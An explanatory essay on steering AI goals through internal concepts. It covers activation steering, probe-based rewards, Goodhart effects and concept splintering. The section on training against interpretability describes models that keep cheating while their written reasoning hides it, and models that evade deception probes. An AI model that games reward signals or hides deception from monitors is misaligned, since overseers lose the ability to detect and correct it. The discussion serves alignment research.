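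When the team published these results, a reader asked why they described the main channel as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it could simply represent where the agent believes the cheese is. The edits fit this second interpretation well. They made the agent act as if the cheese had moved, rather than giving it a new goal, such as avoiding cheese or finding a different object.

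Another experiment supports the same reading. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding it. Adding the vector had no effect, although an agent with a stronger desire for cheese should have gone to it more often. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner attracted the agent to that corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

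The neat set of cheese channels also turned out not to be typical. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, and then a gem. This network had no separate channels for each object. It used the same channels for all of them, and the strength of the activations indicated which object came next. Adding one number to every activation in a layer could therefore change the target. In a maze where the agent could reach all four objects freely, changing one of the later layers gave these results:

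| Number added | Object the agent went for | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| −5.8 | Red key | 52% |

It was hard to predict which number would produce which target. Getting the agent to go for the gem was also difficult, and it worked only 50% of the time even with the best layer.

Setting the activations to zero in three of the maze's four arms sent the agent into the remaining arm every time. But when the experimenter shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the same arms, whatever was in them, so the method controlled where the agent went but not which object it pursued. The thesis also warns that adding a constant may work through a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses to choose a target. Sparse autoencoders didn't reveal separate features for the four objects.

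In *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*, Soares complains that people often misunderstand the diamond maximiser problem. They suggest training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts, but the problem is to build one that cleanly pursues a particular objective. The maze agent did not meet that standard even before anyone edited it. It pursued cheese in some mazes and a corner in others, depending partly on how close the cheese was. Partial control over one of those tendencies leaves the rest in place.

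### A bridge and a personality

Language models provide a more direct test of strengthening a concept. In 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to *Golden Gate Claude*, a modified version of Claude 3 Sonnet, for 24 hours. Researchers had found and strengthened a feature that was active when the model encountered text about the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture of it. When someone asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When someone asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. It was also likely to say that it imagined itself looking like the bridge.

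The model was preoccupied with the bridge, which isn't the same as having the bridge as a goal. Suppose it had to choose between two city budgets. One funds "coastal infrastructure", which includes maintaining the bridge but doesn't mention it. The other spends the same money on a Golden Gate Bridge festival. An agent that cared about the bridge would work out which budget was better for the bridge. Strengthening the feature brings the bridge into every thought, whether the bridge does well or badly in that thought, so the model would probably talk about the festival. In Byrnes's terms, the change affects which thoughts occur but not the value of each thought. Doing the same with "human flourishing" could easily produce a model that brings up human flourishing even when it's irrelevant.

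A character trait is closer to a goal than a landmark is, because it affects a model's behavior on any subject. In 2025, Anthropic developed "persona vectors" for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. According to The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors like sycophancy and evil*, researchers find these vectors by comparing activations with and without the trait, and can then use them to monitor or control it.

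Later work looked for the model's whole default character. Anthropic's *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in several open-weight models that is closely associated with helpful, professional roles. It found that a model's position along this direction depended most strongly on the user's latest message. Requests for technical explanations and well-defined tasks kept the model close to its usual character, but it drifted away when users revealed emotional distress or pressed it to reflect on its own workings. Designers who gave a model good values by adjusting its character would therefore have to keep that character stable, including in conversations with people in distress, where good values matter a great deal.

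### Do language models have a value function?

Byrnes's plan would be easier to apply to a language model if part of it scored thoughts as better or worse. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report what sounds very much like such a part. They trained a probe to predict, from a model's activations, whether it would answer a question correctly. The probe worked about as well when they removed more than 99% of its inputs. They called the remaining neurons "value neurons", and they called others that tracked sudden changes in the chance of success "dopamine neurons".

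To test whether the model depended on its value neurons, the researchers set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. Averaged over four layers, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%. Zeroing random neurons reduced it only to 74.6%. In one of these layers, zeroing the value neurons had little effect on factual recall. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

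Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and point out that the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. The contrast with factual recall doesn't rule this out, because any damage has more chances to cause a mistake in a long calculation than in a short answer. The value neurons were also only modest predictors of whether the model would answer correctly. Across four models and two tests, they ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong 67% of the time, compared with 62% for question length alone.

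Even if the neurons do everything Xu and colleagues suggest, the value they represent is the chance of getting the right answer. That signal can be useful, but changing it wouldn't give the model a new goal, just as changing a student's sense of how an exam is going wouldn't make the student care about something new.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, tested this more directly. They created conversations in which a model had to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from feedback of +1 or −1. They subtracted the model's activations just before it satisfied the rule from those just after, which gave them a direction for being on the right track. Steering Qwen3-8B along this direction made it less likely to reconsider its approach to mathematics problems and made it write code with fewer comments. Steering it the other way made it backtrack more.

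Jiang and colleagues also trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit". After training, the preferred word had the highest value of all the options in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%, which is close to chance. But raising the value of an option in the user's message didn't make the model choose it more often. They concluded that the direction reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, rather than how desirable something is. Byrnes's plan needs a higher value to change what the system chooses, which didn't happen here.

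Other directions do affect choices. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) used steering to attach a positive or negative state to one of two meaningless "zones", then turned the steering off and let the model choose a zone. In seven models from five families, the state affected which zone the model chose, even when the visible text was the same. This is close to Byrnes's story about the moon, in which a one-time intervention makes an arbitrary thing attractive. The effect was nearly absent in a model trained only to predict text, and it emerged when developers trained the model on people's preferences. In language models, then, the link between value and choice may come from the kind of training that Herd hoped to replace.

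Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) showed the strongest control over a model's choices in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly gave a model two tasks, recorded which one it chose, and calculated a utility for each task from these choices. They then trained a probe to predict the utilities, which gave them a "preference vector". To steer the model, they added the vector to the activations for one task's description and subtracted it from the other's. Depending on the direction and strength of the steering, the model Gemma-3-27B chose a given task between about 1% and 99% of the time. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The method worked about equally well when one task was harmful and the other was not.

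Gilg and colleagues applied their vector to particular words in a prompt. Byrnes's plan would need a permanent link, so that anything involving human flourishing gained value automatically. The simplest version would change the activations h in some layer to

h′ = h + α(c·h)p,

where c is the direction for flourishing, p is the preference vector and α sets the strength of the link. The more strongly flourishing is present, the more p the model receives. This would be easy to build into a network's weights, but it has the same flaw as the simple average in Byrnes's model. A request to write an essay against human flourishing activates c as well, so it would become more attractive too.

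The preference vector also scores responses differently depending on which character the model is playing. When the model played its usual assistant, harmless responses scored an average of 4.52 points higher than harmful ones. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, harmful responses scored 1.15 points higher. Gilg and colleagues could still use the vector to control which of two tasks the evil character chose. But in open-ended conversation, adding the vector appeared to make the evil character more evil, so a permanent link could have the same effect whenever human flourishing came up.

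## What happens when a system is optimised towards an internal concept?

Permanently linking a model's concept of human flourishing to its preferences would affect its conversation and also make it search for whatever gave the highest flourishing score. Most of the evidence on what such a search finds comes from experiments that used a concept's score as a reward.

### The best of a thousand options

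Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises it, follows partly from simple statistics. Suppose an AI has 1,000 plans for planting trees, and its tree direction gives each plan a score

S = V + E,

where V is the plan's true value and E is the error in the score. Let V and E be independent, each with a standard normal distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and their correlation with true value is 0.71, so the score is a fairly good guide.

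The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the top score averages about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Because V and E have the same variance, half of that score is error on average, and the top-scoring plan has a true value of only about 2.3.

This is still much better than a random plan, which has an average value of zero. It also pays to keep searching, since the best of a million plans would score about 6.9 and be worth about 3.4. More generally, the expected true value of a plan with score s is

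E[V | S = s] = s · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²),

where σ_V and σ_E are the standard deviations of the true values and the errors. Halving the typical error raises the genuine share of the score from 50% to 80%.

The result changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose they follow a Cauchy distribution, which looks roughly like a bell curve in the middle. The best of 1,000 plans then typically scores around 460, but its true value averages less than 0.01. A plan can reach such a score only through an enormous error, and even an excellent true value of 3 hardly improves its chances. For a large score s, the expected true value is about 2/s, so it falls as the score rises. Picking the best of ten plans would still help somewhat, but searching through thousands would be little better than choosing at random.

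An ordinary test may not reveal which kind of error a concept direction has. If one object in 10,000 gives a huge tree reading without being a tree, a test with 1,000 objects has about a 90% chance of including none of these, so the direction could look perfect. A search through a million objects would find about 100 of them, and one of them would have the highest reading.

The calculation also understates the problem in one respect, because a system in training doesn't choose from a fixed list. It produces more of whatever scored well last time, so it can move step by step towards options that a random list would almost never contain.

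### Images that maximise a neuron

Image classifiers show how strange the highest-scoring inputs can be. A researcher can start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to increase the activation of one neuron, such as the output for "tree". In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) used searches of this kind to make images in which people saw only static or abstract patterns. A network that was good at recognising real photographs assigned these images to familiar categories with more than 99% confidence.

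Some researchers hope that robust classifiers will fix this. To train one, they alter each training picture slightly, in whatever way most confuses the classifier, and keep the correct label. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found that maximising the score of such a classifier produces pictures that people can recognise as the intended object. So the static came partly from ordinary training, and robust training can bring the highest-scoring images closer to the human concept.

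But robust training protects only against small alterations, and an AI pursuing a goal can make large ones. It also doesn't stop an AI from holding a good photograph of a tree in front of the camera, just as a diamond maximiser could hold a photograph of a diamond in front of its webcam.

### The same probe as a selector and as a reward

The harm the errors do depends on how hard a system optimises. In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested one probe under light and heavy optimisation pressure. They used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and an arithmetic game called Countdown, in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A simple program can check every answer, so the researchers always knew whether an answer was correct as well as how the probe scored it.

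The researchers first trained the model with the checking program as the reward, then trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether its solution was correct. Given a correct and an incorrect solution, the probe scored the correct one higher about 98% of the time.

The probe worked very well for choosing between answers. The model's first answer was right 54.9% of the time, but when it wrote 16 answers and the probe picked one, accuracy rose to 67.0%. When the model answered only the half of the problems where the probe was most confident, it got 98% right.

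Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's score as the reward, and accuracy fell by 25 percentage points. The probe had partly learned to recognise stylistic features that usually accompanied correct solutions, and training reinforced those features. Before this training, adding the probe's direction to the model's activations had affected accuracy no more than adding a random direction. This suggests that the probe detected a by-product of correct reasoning rather than something the model used to reason.

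Multiplying the probe's score by the checking program's result prevented the collapse, because wrong answers then received very little reward, but it brought no statistically significant gain. This safeguard requires a reliable check on the true value, which designers don't have for human flourishing. The experiment is small, and Yeung and Ramaswamy did not repeat the collapse with a larger model. Still, it clearly shows that a nearly perfect detector can make a very poor goal.

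### Rewards for correcting false claims

Prasad and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, had much better results with a larger model. They wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims, known as hallucinations, in long answers about subjects such as biology, law and history. Their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), works as follows:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
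2. When a claim looks false, the model reconsiders it separately and decides whether to keep, withdraw or correct it.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the response. A probe on the copy's activations estimates whether the withdrawal or correction succeeded.
4. Reinforcement learning strengthens the responses that score well.

The original model also judged whether each response was readable and on topic. The reward was the product of these judgements and the probe's score, so gibberish that scored well on the probe would get a low reward.

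The frozen copy matters because training can raise a probe's score in two ways. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes text y, and s(y) the score that the probe gives it. The average score is the sum of π(y)s(y) over all texts, and a small training step changes it by approximately

Σ s(y) Δπ(y) + Σ π(y) Δs(y).

The first sum is the effect of writing different texts. The second is the effect of the same texts getting different scores because the activations have changed, which does not make the answers more accurate. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this split. With a frozen copy, s(y) depends only on the text, so the second sum is zero. The model can then raise its score only by writing different texts, though these might still include texts that the probe wrongly scores highly.

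The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% on new questions. This includes a final step in which the trained model writes 32 versions of each correction and the probes pick the best. The reduction has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text improve what the model writes next | 35 |
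| Corrections and withdrawals deal with the false claims themselves | 13 |

The largest part of the benefit comes from a correction's effect on the text that follows. A model that gives the wrong birthplace for a scientist and corrects it at once is less likely to invent a childhood there. Much of this benefit doesn't require any training on the probes. Prasad and colleagues report in their account of the project for Goodfire that placing corrections in the untrained model's text already gives a reduction of 24.9 points. The trained model reached a 31% reduction with its corrections kept out of the text, about the same as the untrained model with monitoring and corrections in the text.

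So only the 10-point improvement clearly shows that optimising towards a concept changed how the model normally writes. The improvement is modest, but it doesn't seem to come from making the answers vaguer or worse. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, and the trained model's scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

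The share of successful corrections also kept rising as the probes selected from more candidates, up to 256. With 256 candidates, the probes did nearly 15 percentage points better than asking Gemma to grade its own corrections. If the probes' errors had very heavy tails, the results should have got worse as the number of candidates grew. The probes worked equally well on the trained model's own activations, even though training had used the frozen copy.

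Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on calculating rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that using Gemini with web search as the judge would have cost $344,064. The probes were cheaper because they were trained once on Gemini's labels and then replaced it as the judge. But the final evaluation also used Gemini, so it would miss any systematic errors in those labels. The researchers checked labels by hand to reduce this risk.

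In their experiment, which ran for only 360 training steps, it was easier for the model to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probe. They also warn that this could plausibly change with further optimisation.

### Toxic replies

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared training a model with a probe, which detects toxicity inside the model, and with a classifier that reads its text. Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. The researchers used a probe to pick the least and most toxic reply in each set, then trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. Averaging ten probes gave 15%, and using the text classifier instead gave 11%.

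The comparison favours the text classifier, because Wehner and Fritz also used it to measure the final toxicity. It had supplied the labels for training the probes as well. The differences are small, and the test had only 100 comments, so a gap of three percentage points is three replies. The researchers also trained each version only once.

More surprisingly, toxicity remained easy to detect. After the model was trained with one probe, a newly trained probe ranked a toxic reply above a harmless one 93% of the time, compared with only 77% after training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to prefer replies according to a probe makes the model more likely to keep the relevant representation.

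They also tried a more direct method. While the model learned to imitate toxic comments, they penalised activations that the probe classified as toxic. In terms of the two sums above, this lets training change the score of a given text directly. Ordinary training on these comments raised the share of toxic replies to 38%, and the penalty lowered this only to 35%.

### Concepts that move together

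Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used concept scores to adjust an existing reward. Developers often train a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred responses may share features that nobody intended to reward, such as heavy use of bold text. Bhalla and colleagues found such features with sparse autoencoders and then subtracted a concept's score from the reward:

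r′(y) = r(y) − λs(y),

where λ sets the strength of the correction. To encourage a concept, they added its score instead.

The effect on an ideal learner is easy to calculate. If training maximises the reward but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, the best solution is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp[r(y)/β],

where π₀ is the original model and β is the strength of that penalty. With λ/β = 0.5, a response whose unwanted concept score is two points higher becomes e⁻¹, or about 0.37, times as likely relative to other responses as it would otherwise have been.

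By the same formula, a rare error can become common when designers reward a concept. Suppose ordinary responses score 0, but once in 10,000 times the model writes a strange response that scores 20. Rewarding the concept with the same strength multiplies the odds of the strange response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so it would make up more than two thirds of the model's responses. Keeping a model close to its original behaviour limits this problem but doesn't prevent it if the errors are large enough.

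Correcting the reward worked well for some broad behaviours. Training on Dolci, a widely used preference dataset, had made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues tried several remedies on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Correcting the reward was the only one that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. They could also make a model more playful by increasing the weight on that trait, though its general ability fell roughly in proportion.

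More specific behaviours were harder to change. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the training data from encouraging four: flattering users about their physics ideas, writing questionable fan fiction, recognising which benchmark a question came from, and inventing links to sensitive resources. Only the invented links decreased reliably. Even for simple matters of style, targeting one habit usually changed others. For example, discouraging bold text could also reduce tables and emojis. Using individual sparse autoencoder features caused fewer side effects but reduced the targeted habit less.

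Bhalla and colleagues attribute these failures to their assumption that concepts are independent. That assumption fits human flourishing poorly, because flourishing overlaps with health, wealth, pleasure and approval. A reward for flourishing might mostly increase whichever of these was easiest for the model to produce.

Fel and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, show a more precise use of internal concepts. They distinguish between a model expressing a concept and relying on it. A model that screens job applications may recognise an applicant's gender, but its decision shouldn't depend on gender. To enforce this, they measure how much the model's output would change if the concept's strength changed, and penalise the square of that change.

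One of their tests used pictures in which waterbirds always appeared against water and land birds against land, so the labels alone couldn't show whether the task was about birds or backgrounds. Examples left the same kind of ambiguity in the conversation about trees. Here, penalising reliance on the model's internal concept of the background resolved it, and accuracy on birds in the "wrong" setting reached the highest level possible for the test. But the researchers already knew that the background was the problem and could find that concept inside the model.

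### Rewards for robots

A robot in training is often rewarded only when it completes a task, which may happen too rarely for it to learn. An internal concept could provide more frequent feedback. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) tested this on Octo-Base, a model that controls simulated robots. Some of its sparse autoencoder features tracked which task the robot was doing and how far it had got, and in a small pilot these features were associated with success. At each stage, the experimenters generated several candidate movements and chose the one with the best feature score.

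The chosen movements had much higher scores than random ones, but the robot completed only one of four tasks. It also completed one of four when the movements were chosen at random or by random features, while the unmodified model completed all four. With four attempts per method, a difference between one success and two or three could easily be due to chance. The result still shows that a rising internal score is weak evidence of improvement, since the selection method raised the score as intended but brought no visible benefit.

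Image-text models have been more useful. CLIP, for example, learned from captioned pictures to represent images and text as vectors in the same space. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde et al., 2023) used CLIP to train a simulated humanoid. The reward depended on how closely CLIP's vector for an image of the humanoid matched its vector for a one-sentence description of a pose. The humanoid learned to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position. Larger CLIP models gave better rewards, and the failures reflected the models' known weaknesses, such as poor spatial reasoning.

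*Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (2026), a more recent study of simulated surgical tasks, compared several rewards of this sort. Its own method uses a model to identify from images of an attempt which phase of the task the robot has reached and when it first got there.

| Feedback | Average success |
|---|---|
| Reward for completing the task only | 12.3% |
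| Standard CLIP reward | 44.0% |
| Stronger version of the CLIP reward | 52.1% |
| Phase reached and time of arrival | 75.2% |
| True phases, taken from the simulator | 88.6% |

Average success rose from 76.8% to 84.2% when GPT-5.4's feedback gave the phase and arrival time instead of a single number. This may be because a similarity score changes slightly with every movement, including those unrelated to the task, while the phase changes only when something important happens.

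These are good results for using learned concepts as goals. However, a picture shows fairly well whether a robot has succeeded at these tasks, and the robots had little ability to find ways to mislead the judge. Neither would be true of a highly capable AI trying to promote human welfare.

### The dispute over training on internals

Designers also need a model's internals to check whether training has worked. Some researchers think that using the internals as a reward will make them useless for this check. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

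The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025): developers may train a model on its outputs, but never on what they learn by examining how it produced them. His main evidence is an OpenAI study of a model's written reasoning, not its activations. A little training against a monitor that read this reasoning improved the model, but with more training, the model kept cheating and its reasoning no longer showed it. Mowshowitz adds that developers can apply the same pressure indirectly, for instance by changing the training tasks each time a monitor finds a problem.

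Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 100 models are deceptive, and a detector catches 18 of these without any false alarms. If developers use it only as a test, they reject those 18, and 2 of the remaining 82 (2.4%) are deceptive. If they train against the detector instead, all 100 models may pass. If training makes half of the deceptive models honest and the other half undetectable, 10% of the models that pass are deceptive. If it makes 95% of the deceptive models honest, only 1% are. In this example, training leaves a smaller share of deceptive models than testing alone only if it makes more than about 88% of the deceptive models honest.

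Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that the technique is worth studying because nobody knows what this percentage is. He says all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept behaviour as a stand-in but forbid the use of internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify internally, such as acting well for the right reasons and not just because someone is watching.

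Nanda expects training to produce whatever is easiest to learn, so a probe doesn't have to be impossible to evade, as long as the desired behaviour is easier to learn than evasion. The hallucination experiment seems to fit this. He is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model trains, since these might eventually leave the model with no representation that a probe can read. He also doubts that interpretability is yet a reliable enough test for losing that test to be decisive, and says he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

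Critics replied in the comments that developers need a detector that played no part in training, because otherwise they can't tell whether training on internals has removed bad behaviour or hidden it. One critic also expected companies to adopt any profitable method unless someone had already proved that it hides problems. Nanda answered that interpretability includes many techniques, and that one may still work after another has failed. Another commenter pointed out that the reward models companies have long used are essentially probes on a language model's last layer.

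The experiments so far support Nanda's case for research more than they support an absolute ban. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) found that training against a deception probe produced honest models under some settings and evasive ones under others, and that internal representations drifted even without a penalty from the probe. In most cases Fel and colleagues studied, a new linear probe could still find the concept after training. The original probe also remained largely reliable if training could not directly change its score for a given text. When they trained models to be less harmful, a probe on a frozen copy gave better results than the continually updated probes they tried, and left harmfulness easier to monitor. This result fits Nanda's worry about retraining.

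These experiments do not show that the methods would be safe for a much more capable system. Mowshowitz is concerned about strong optimisation, but most of the encouraging results come from short training runs or small models.

Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are right about language models, but that a brain-like AI could avoid the most obvious form of the problem. His argument, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), starts from compassion. People can feel distress because they believe a distant friend is suffering, without seeing or hearing it. So the brain's reward system must somehow respond to particular beliefs, which makes it a kind of interpretability tool. Yet the rewards don't simply teach people to believe their friends are fine.

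Byrnes explains this by the separation between beliefs and desires. Beliefs change when predictions fail, and desires change in response to rewards. A reward that depends on the system's beliefs changes its desires without directly changing the beliefs that the tool reads, so training has no direct way to make the tool less accurate. In a language model, by contrast, the same weights underlie both beliefs and desires, and a reward can change all of them.

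On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction saying he had oversimplified. Suppose the system already has two deceptive plans, one that triggers the detector and one that doesn't. Learning from predictions won't create or favour the undetected plan. But if the system happens to try that plan and gets a reward, it will try it more often. It might also reach such a plan gradually, through a series of partly successful ones.

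The correction corresponds to the first of the two sums in the hallucination experiment. Separating beliefs from desires, like freezing a copy of the model, stops rewards from directly changing how the detector scores a given thought, but rewards can still reinforce thoughts that the detector scores wrongly. People do something similar when they avoid news of a sick friend because it upsets them, which changes what they think about but not their beliefs about illness.

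Byrnes still considers the brain-like design much less obviously doomed than the equivalent for language models, because rewards can't directly rewrite what the system has learned about the world. This seems right, but the protection depends on undetected bad plans being rare among those the system considers. A more capable system would consider more plans, and would be more likely to find a bad one that goes undetected. A commenter suggested giving language models a similar separation by applying these rewards only to the weights responsible for desires. The commenter acknowledged that such weights may not exist, and that it isn't clear how to create them without making the model less capable.

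## Does the target keep its meaning as the AI learns?

A goal that refers to a learned concept can go wrong as the AI learns and the world changes. New facts or technologies may separate properties that used to occur together, leaving it undetermined which of them the concept was about. Further training may also move the concept to a different direction in the model's activations, so that a goal linked to the old direction no longer refers to the concept.

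### How a concept splits

"Human flourishing" covers several properties that usually occur together. People who flourish tend to feel content, have friends and projects they care about, and be healthy. An AI could learn the concept from any mixture of these and still classify almost every life in its training data correctly. The mixtures disagree about more unusual lives, such as those of people who have changed themselves greatly:

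| Life | Feels content | Has friends and projects | Has a healthy human body |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thriving person today | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A miserable person today | No | No | No |
| Someone who altered their brain to stay content, then gave up friends and work | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone who moved their mind into a computer, along with their friends and work | Yes | Yes | No |

An AI that took flourishing to mean contentment might encourage everyone to choose the third life, while one that took it to require a healthy human body might try to prevent the fourth. The first two lives give no reason to prefer either definition.

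Designers might get little warning of this. Suppose two definitions each give every life a score, the scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and a life counts as flourishing if its score is above average. The definitions then agree on a share

1 − arccos(ρ)/π

of lives. With a correlation of 0.95, they agree on about 90%, and many of the rest are borderline cases that people would argue about anyway. If people become able to change each property separately and the correlation falls to zero, the definitions agree on only half.

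New facts can have the same effect, as when the diamond maximiser learned nuclear physics. The theorem about natural latents does not rule this out, because it assumes that both learners make the same predictions, and predictions can change. For example, contentment stops being evidence of friendship once people can easily have one without the other.

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this problem "model splintering". He places all such changes on a continuum, from a car painted a new colour to a revolution in physics. Some old concepts have only one natural successor, but "temperature" has at least two, the physical quantity and the feeling of heat or cold. Armstrong thinks human rights have been fairly easy to extend partly because a clear line separates humans from other animals. If large numbers of Neanderthals were still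 alive, it would be harder to say who had which rights. People who change themselves greatly could make the line similarly unclear.

### Values and the extension of concepts

Christiano and colleagues hoped that designers could train the vault's AI to answer factual questions without first teaching it human values. In *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, Miles argues that this will fail in situations far from the training examples, because people revise their concepts when they encounter something sufficiently new, and their values affect how they do it. A dataset of factual questions is designed to leave those values out, so an AI could learn exactly how people use a concept now and still be unable to predict how they would extend it.

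Flint gives the example of a paragliding event that distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the required licence. It wasn't difficult to decide how to treat this pilot, but the people at the event had to consider what they wanted the distinction for, because the distinction alone didn't settle the matter.

Another of his examples is a robot surgeon that turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy but starves, because its body can't use any food on Earth. If the robot did the same to a diamond, nobody would mind. So whether mirroring something takes a concept too far depends on what people value about the thing.

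Flint also looked for a proof that the task is impossible. He imagined a method that learns from cases people can judge, never says "yes" when the true answer is "no", and correctly says "yes" to at least one case beyond its examples. Designers could add the new answers to the examples and run the method again. If the method kept working, this process could stop only once it had answered every case correctly. A limited set of factual answers would then have taught an AI how to extend a concept to any situation, and Flint asked where the information about human values would have come from. He did not find a formal contradiction, or show that the process would ever finish.

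One commenter replied that the argument shifts from questions with clear answers to cases where the question no longer has a clear meaning, and that its puzzling conclusion concerns those cases. Another pointed out that the process might stop after covering only the cases that follow safely from the examples.

A third reply was that the AI doesn't have to classify everything. It could label unclear cases "ambiguous" and choose plans whose results are clearly good. For example, it doesn't need to know whether every possible arrangement of molecules counts as a person to make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano. An AI that promotes flourishing could help people whose lives would plainly improve, and leave open whether the uploaded mind listed in the table is flourishing.

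Flint answers that recognising unclear cases also requires values. Turning a dog around is harmless and mirroring it is fatal, but someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would see no reason to hesitate over either. This is a good objection to relying on abstention alone, though Flint grants that the ordinary factual question "Will the dog be able to eat?" would have exposed the problem. Part of the difficulty is therefore knowing what to ask. Abstention also works better for plans the AI can reject than for changes people make themselves. If someone asks for help moving their mind into a computer, the AI has to do something, even if it only refuses.

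The argument is weaker for concepts learned from human writing. Miles's claim is about a dataset of factual questions, whereas a language model also learns from centuries of moral argument. Armstrong mentions the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. A model that has learned from many such cases might predict quite well how people would extend "flourishing", but the AI's goal would also have to follow that prediction.

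### Byrnes's answer

Byrnes's plan to make an AI place a high value on "human flourishing" doesn't ensure that the concept will keep its meaning as the AI learns. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), he describes the concept as a complicated, not very coherent bundle of associations. The AI would judge plans by how well they matched this bundle. As it learned more and the world changed, the associations could separate, and the AI would somehow settle on what it cared about. Byrnes writes that "we have no control over how that process will unfold", and that the plan is to hope for the best.

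He also accepts that the AI might stop people from changing themselves greatly, because the result would match "human flourishing" poorly. Suppose a thriving person today matches the concept fully and is worth 10, while an equally happy uploaded mind matches it half as well. In Byrnes's averaging model, the uploaded mind is worth about 5, so the AI would count each upload as the loss of half a flourishing life, even if the uploaded person was delighted.

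A goal that includes a rule for extending it to new situations might avoid this problem. One candidate is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer. Byrnes considered this target but decided it was too abstract to match against real situations. He says the things most similar to it in his own mind are philosophical blog posts.

Byrnes has since argued that people can use all of their moral reasoning to judge whether something counts as human flourishing, while an AI would only be matching a pattern. A commenter thought this underestimated current AI systems, which already generalise human moral judgements to new situations fairly well. Both could be right, because a model might predict human judgements accurately while its goal was still defined by the old pattern. Designers could instead define the goal by the predicted judgements,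 but then the AI could succeed by misleading the people whose judgements it predicts.

### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong's proposal, concept extrapolation, is meant to give people some control over how a concept splits. The AI first learns from labelled examples, then encounters unlabelled cases in which familiar features no longer occur together. It forms several definitions that fit all the old labels but classify the new cases differently. It can ask a person which definition is right, or choose actions that do reasonably well under all of them.

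The new cases also show the AI which definitions to consider. Suppose it has learned to distinguish pictures of two zeros, one above the other, from pictures of two ones. It could have used any curve of any digit to do this. If it now sees many pictures of a zero above a one, it has reason to treat the top and bottom digits as separate features and can ignore most other possibilities. Similarly, the altered lives in the table give it a reason to treat contentment and friendship as separate.

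Armstrong suggests that one way to act cautiously is to add the logarithms of the values that the definitions assign to a plan:

U = log U₁ + log U₂.

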